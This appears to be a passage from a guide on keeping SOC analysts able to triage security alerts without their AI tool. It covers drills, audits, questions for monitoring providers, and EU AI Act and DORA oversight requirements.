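Suppose three analysts work weekdays only and receive 60 alerts a day, of which the AI closes 50. Triaging all 60 by hand takes 15 of their 24 staff hours, so this team, unlike the larger one, can work a whole day without the AI. One such day a month takes an extra 150 hours a year and replaces both the blind sample and the outage drills.

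The harder problem for such a small team is finding someone independent to write and mark the tests. Each analyst could write a third of the cases and take the other two-thirds, or the team could swap disguised cases with a similar company. Exercises don't need a test network either. *Toss If Perishable* describes a Mock-SOC scenario about a forged login pass. Much of the reasoning consisted of comparing login records with a list of who was allowed to use which machine, which a team could do with two spreadsheets.

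### A company that buys its monitoring

A company that pays an outside firm to watch its systems can't schedule that firm's analysts, but it can ask questions before it signs or renews the contract.

| Question for the provider | An answer that should worry the company |
|---|---|
| What share of our alerts does an AI close without anyone reading them? | "Experts oversee everything", with no figure |
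| How many alerts can your analysts read by hand in a day, for all customers together? | No figure, or no rule about whose alerts come first |
| How did your analysts score on their last test without AI, and who wrote the cases? | A list of certificates |
| When did you last run a shift without AI, and which faults are still open? | A written plan but no date |
| May we plant simulated attacks without warning your analysts? | Only with notice |
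| Will you tell us before you change the AI model or let it close more kinds of alert? | Only afterwards |

The question about volume matters most. Suppose a provider has 20 customers like the invented company and 12 analysts on each shift. Without AI, its analysts could read about 6% of the alerts that arrive each day (1,152 of 18,000). A customer whose alerts came last in the queue would have no monitoring during an outage.

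The company should also run its own test twice a quarter, in which someone signs in to a test account from an unusual place, adds a mail-forwarding rule and times how long the provider takes to call. At least two employees need to be able to search the logs and lock accounts themselves, because the provider may be unreachable during an incident.

### What the law requires

Few of these practices are compulsory. The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring them, with two articles on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 covers how suppliers design these systems. According to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, it requires a way for people to override an output or halt the system.

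The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", monitor the systems, and keep their logs for at least six months. If organisations have reason to think that using a system as instructed may create a risk covered by the AI Act, they must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the authorities. The article doesn't define competence or require overseers to show that they can do the work without the AI.

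These articles probably don't apply to a SOC's triage tool. The high-risk category most likely to cover one is safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. But the Act's recital 55, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples for an energy grid. It excludes AI that watches the grid's networks for intruders, but includes AI that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions such as shutdowns. An operator whose tool did both would need legal advice.

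These examples accompany draft guidelines, and McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* interprets the guidelines the same way. The exclusion also covers only this category. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, notes that classification depends on a system's purpose and how an organisation uses it, so a security tool that a company used to judge employees' work might be classified differently. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that even for high-risk systems, the EU has delayed many of the obligations until 2027 or 2028.

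Article 4 of the EU AI Act applies to SOCs because it covers staff who work with any AI system. It used to require employers to ensure that these staff had enough "AI literacy". In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this to a requirement to take measures that support AI literacy. Employers don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). A team could comply fully and still be unable to triage an alert by hand.

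Financial firms in the EU have firmer duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Most must test their technology continuity plans at least once a year, and some must also undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. DORA sets no standard for what analysts must be able to do without AI, but the yearly test is a good time for an outage drill, and a bank could ask for part of the simulated attack to be run with its AI switched off.

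### An audit that can fail the team

Because the law requires so little, a company has to set up its own check. The auditor should not report to the head of the SOC. For example, an internal auditor could work with an analyst from another company. They need the authority to fail the team, and a failure needs consequences. In the invented company, the AI isn't allowed to close any new types of alert until the team passes again.

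| What the auditor checks | How | The team fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | Compares a random selection of the quarter's unaided alerts with the SIEM's own search history | An analyst counted as qualified did fewer than 90, or the searches came from the AI's account |
| Test scores | Recalculates d′ from the raw answers | The year's score is below 1.99 |
| Drill findings | Asks an analyst to use each fix, such as a direct login | A fix marked "closed" doesn't work, or a fault has stayed open for more than 90 days without a signed reason |
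| Closed tickets | Has an outside analyst redo 50 of them without seeing the AI's text | The linked records don't support the verdict in more than five |

The limit of 1.99 is lower than the team's target of 2.12 because test scores vary by chance. Over a year, 15 analysts answer 1,500 test cases. If half of them are attacks, the standard error of d′ is about 0.08, and a team exactly on target would fail about one year in 20. A team whose true score was 1.54 would almost never pass. The standard error is somewhat larger if several analysts answer the same cases.

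Banstola and colleagues suggest having independent analysts redo tickets. Redoing 50 tickets takes about 12 hours and will rarely uncover a missed attack, but it shows whether the evidence on file justified each decision. They add that outside assessors may not capture analysts' judgement about when to use the tool, so the auditor should also watch part of a shift.

### How programmes become paperwork

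The quickest way to audit a practice is to record that it exists without checking whether it works. IAPP reports that companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart. A SOC does the same when it files an attendance list for an exercise but no scores.

Practice crammed into the end of a quarter is another warning sign. An analyst who did all 90 alerts in the last week of March met the quarterly minimum but went almost three months without practice. The auditor should check the dates as well as the total, and the team could require at least 20 alerts a month.

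Tests also tend to get easier, because the person who writes the cases usually works with the analysts being tested and would rather not report a bad result. If scores rise every quarter but analysts still miss planted attacks in live work at the same rate, the test has probably become easier or the analysts have learned its cases. Replacing 25% of the cases each time, and having an outsider write some of the new ones, makes both problems less likely.

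Managers may also mark a problem found in a drill as fixed when they have only edited the plan. If the drill showed that night staff couldn't lock accounts, someone adds "contact the day team" to the document. Night staff would still be unable to lock an account that an intruder took over at 3 a.m., and it would stay open until the day team arrived at 9.

The most damaging change is to lower the standard until the team meets it. A lower standard is sometimes reasonable, for instance when a second tool now covers part of the risk. But someone who would have to answer for a missed intrusion should approve the change, and the auditor should compare each year's standard with the one before.
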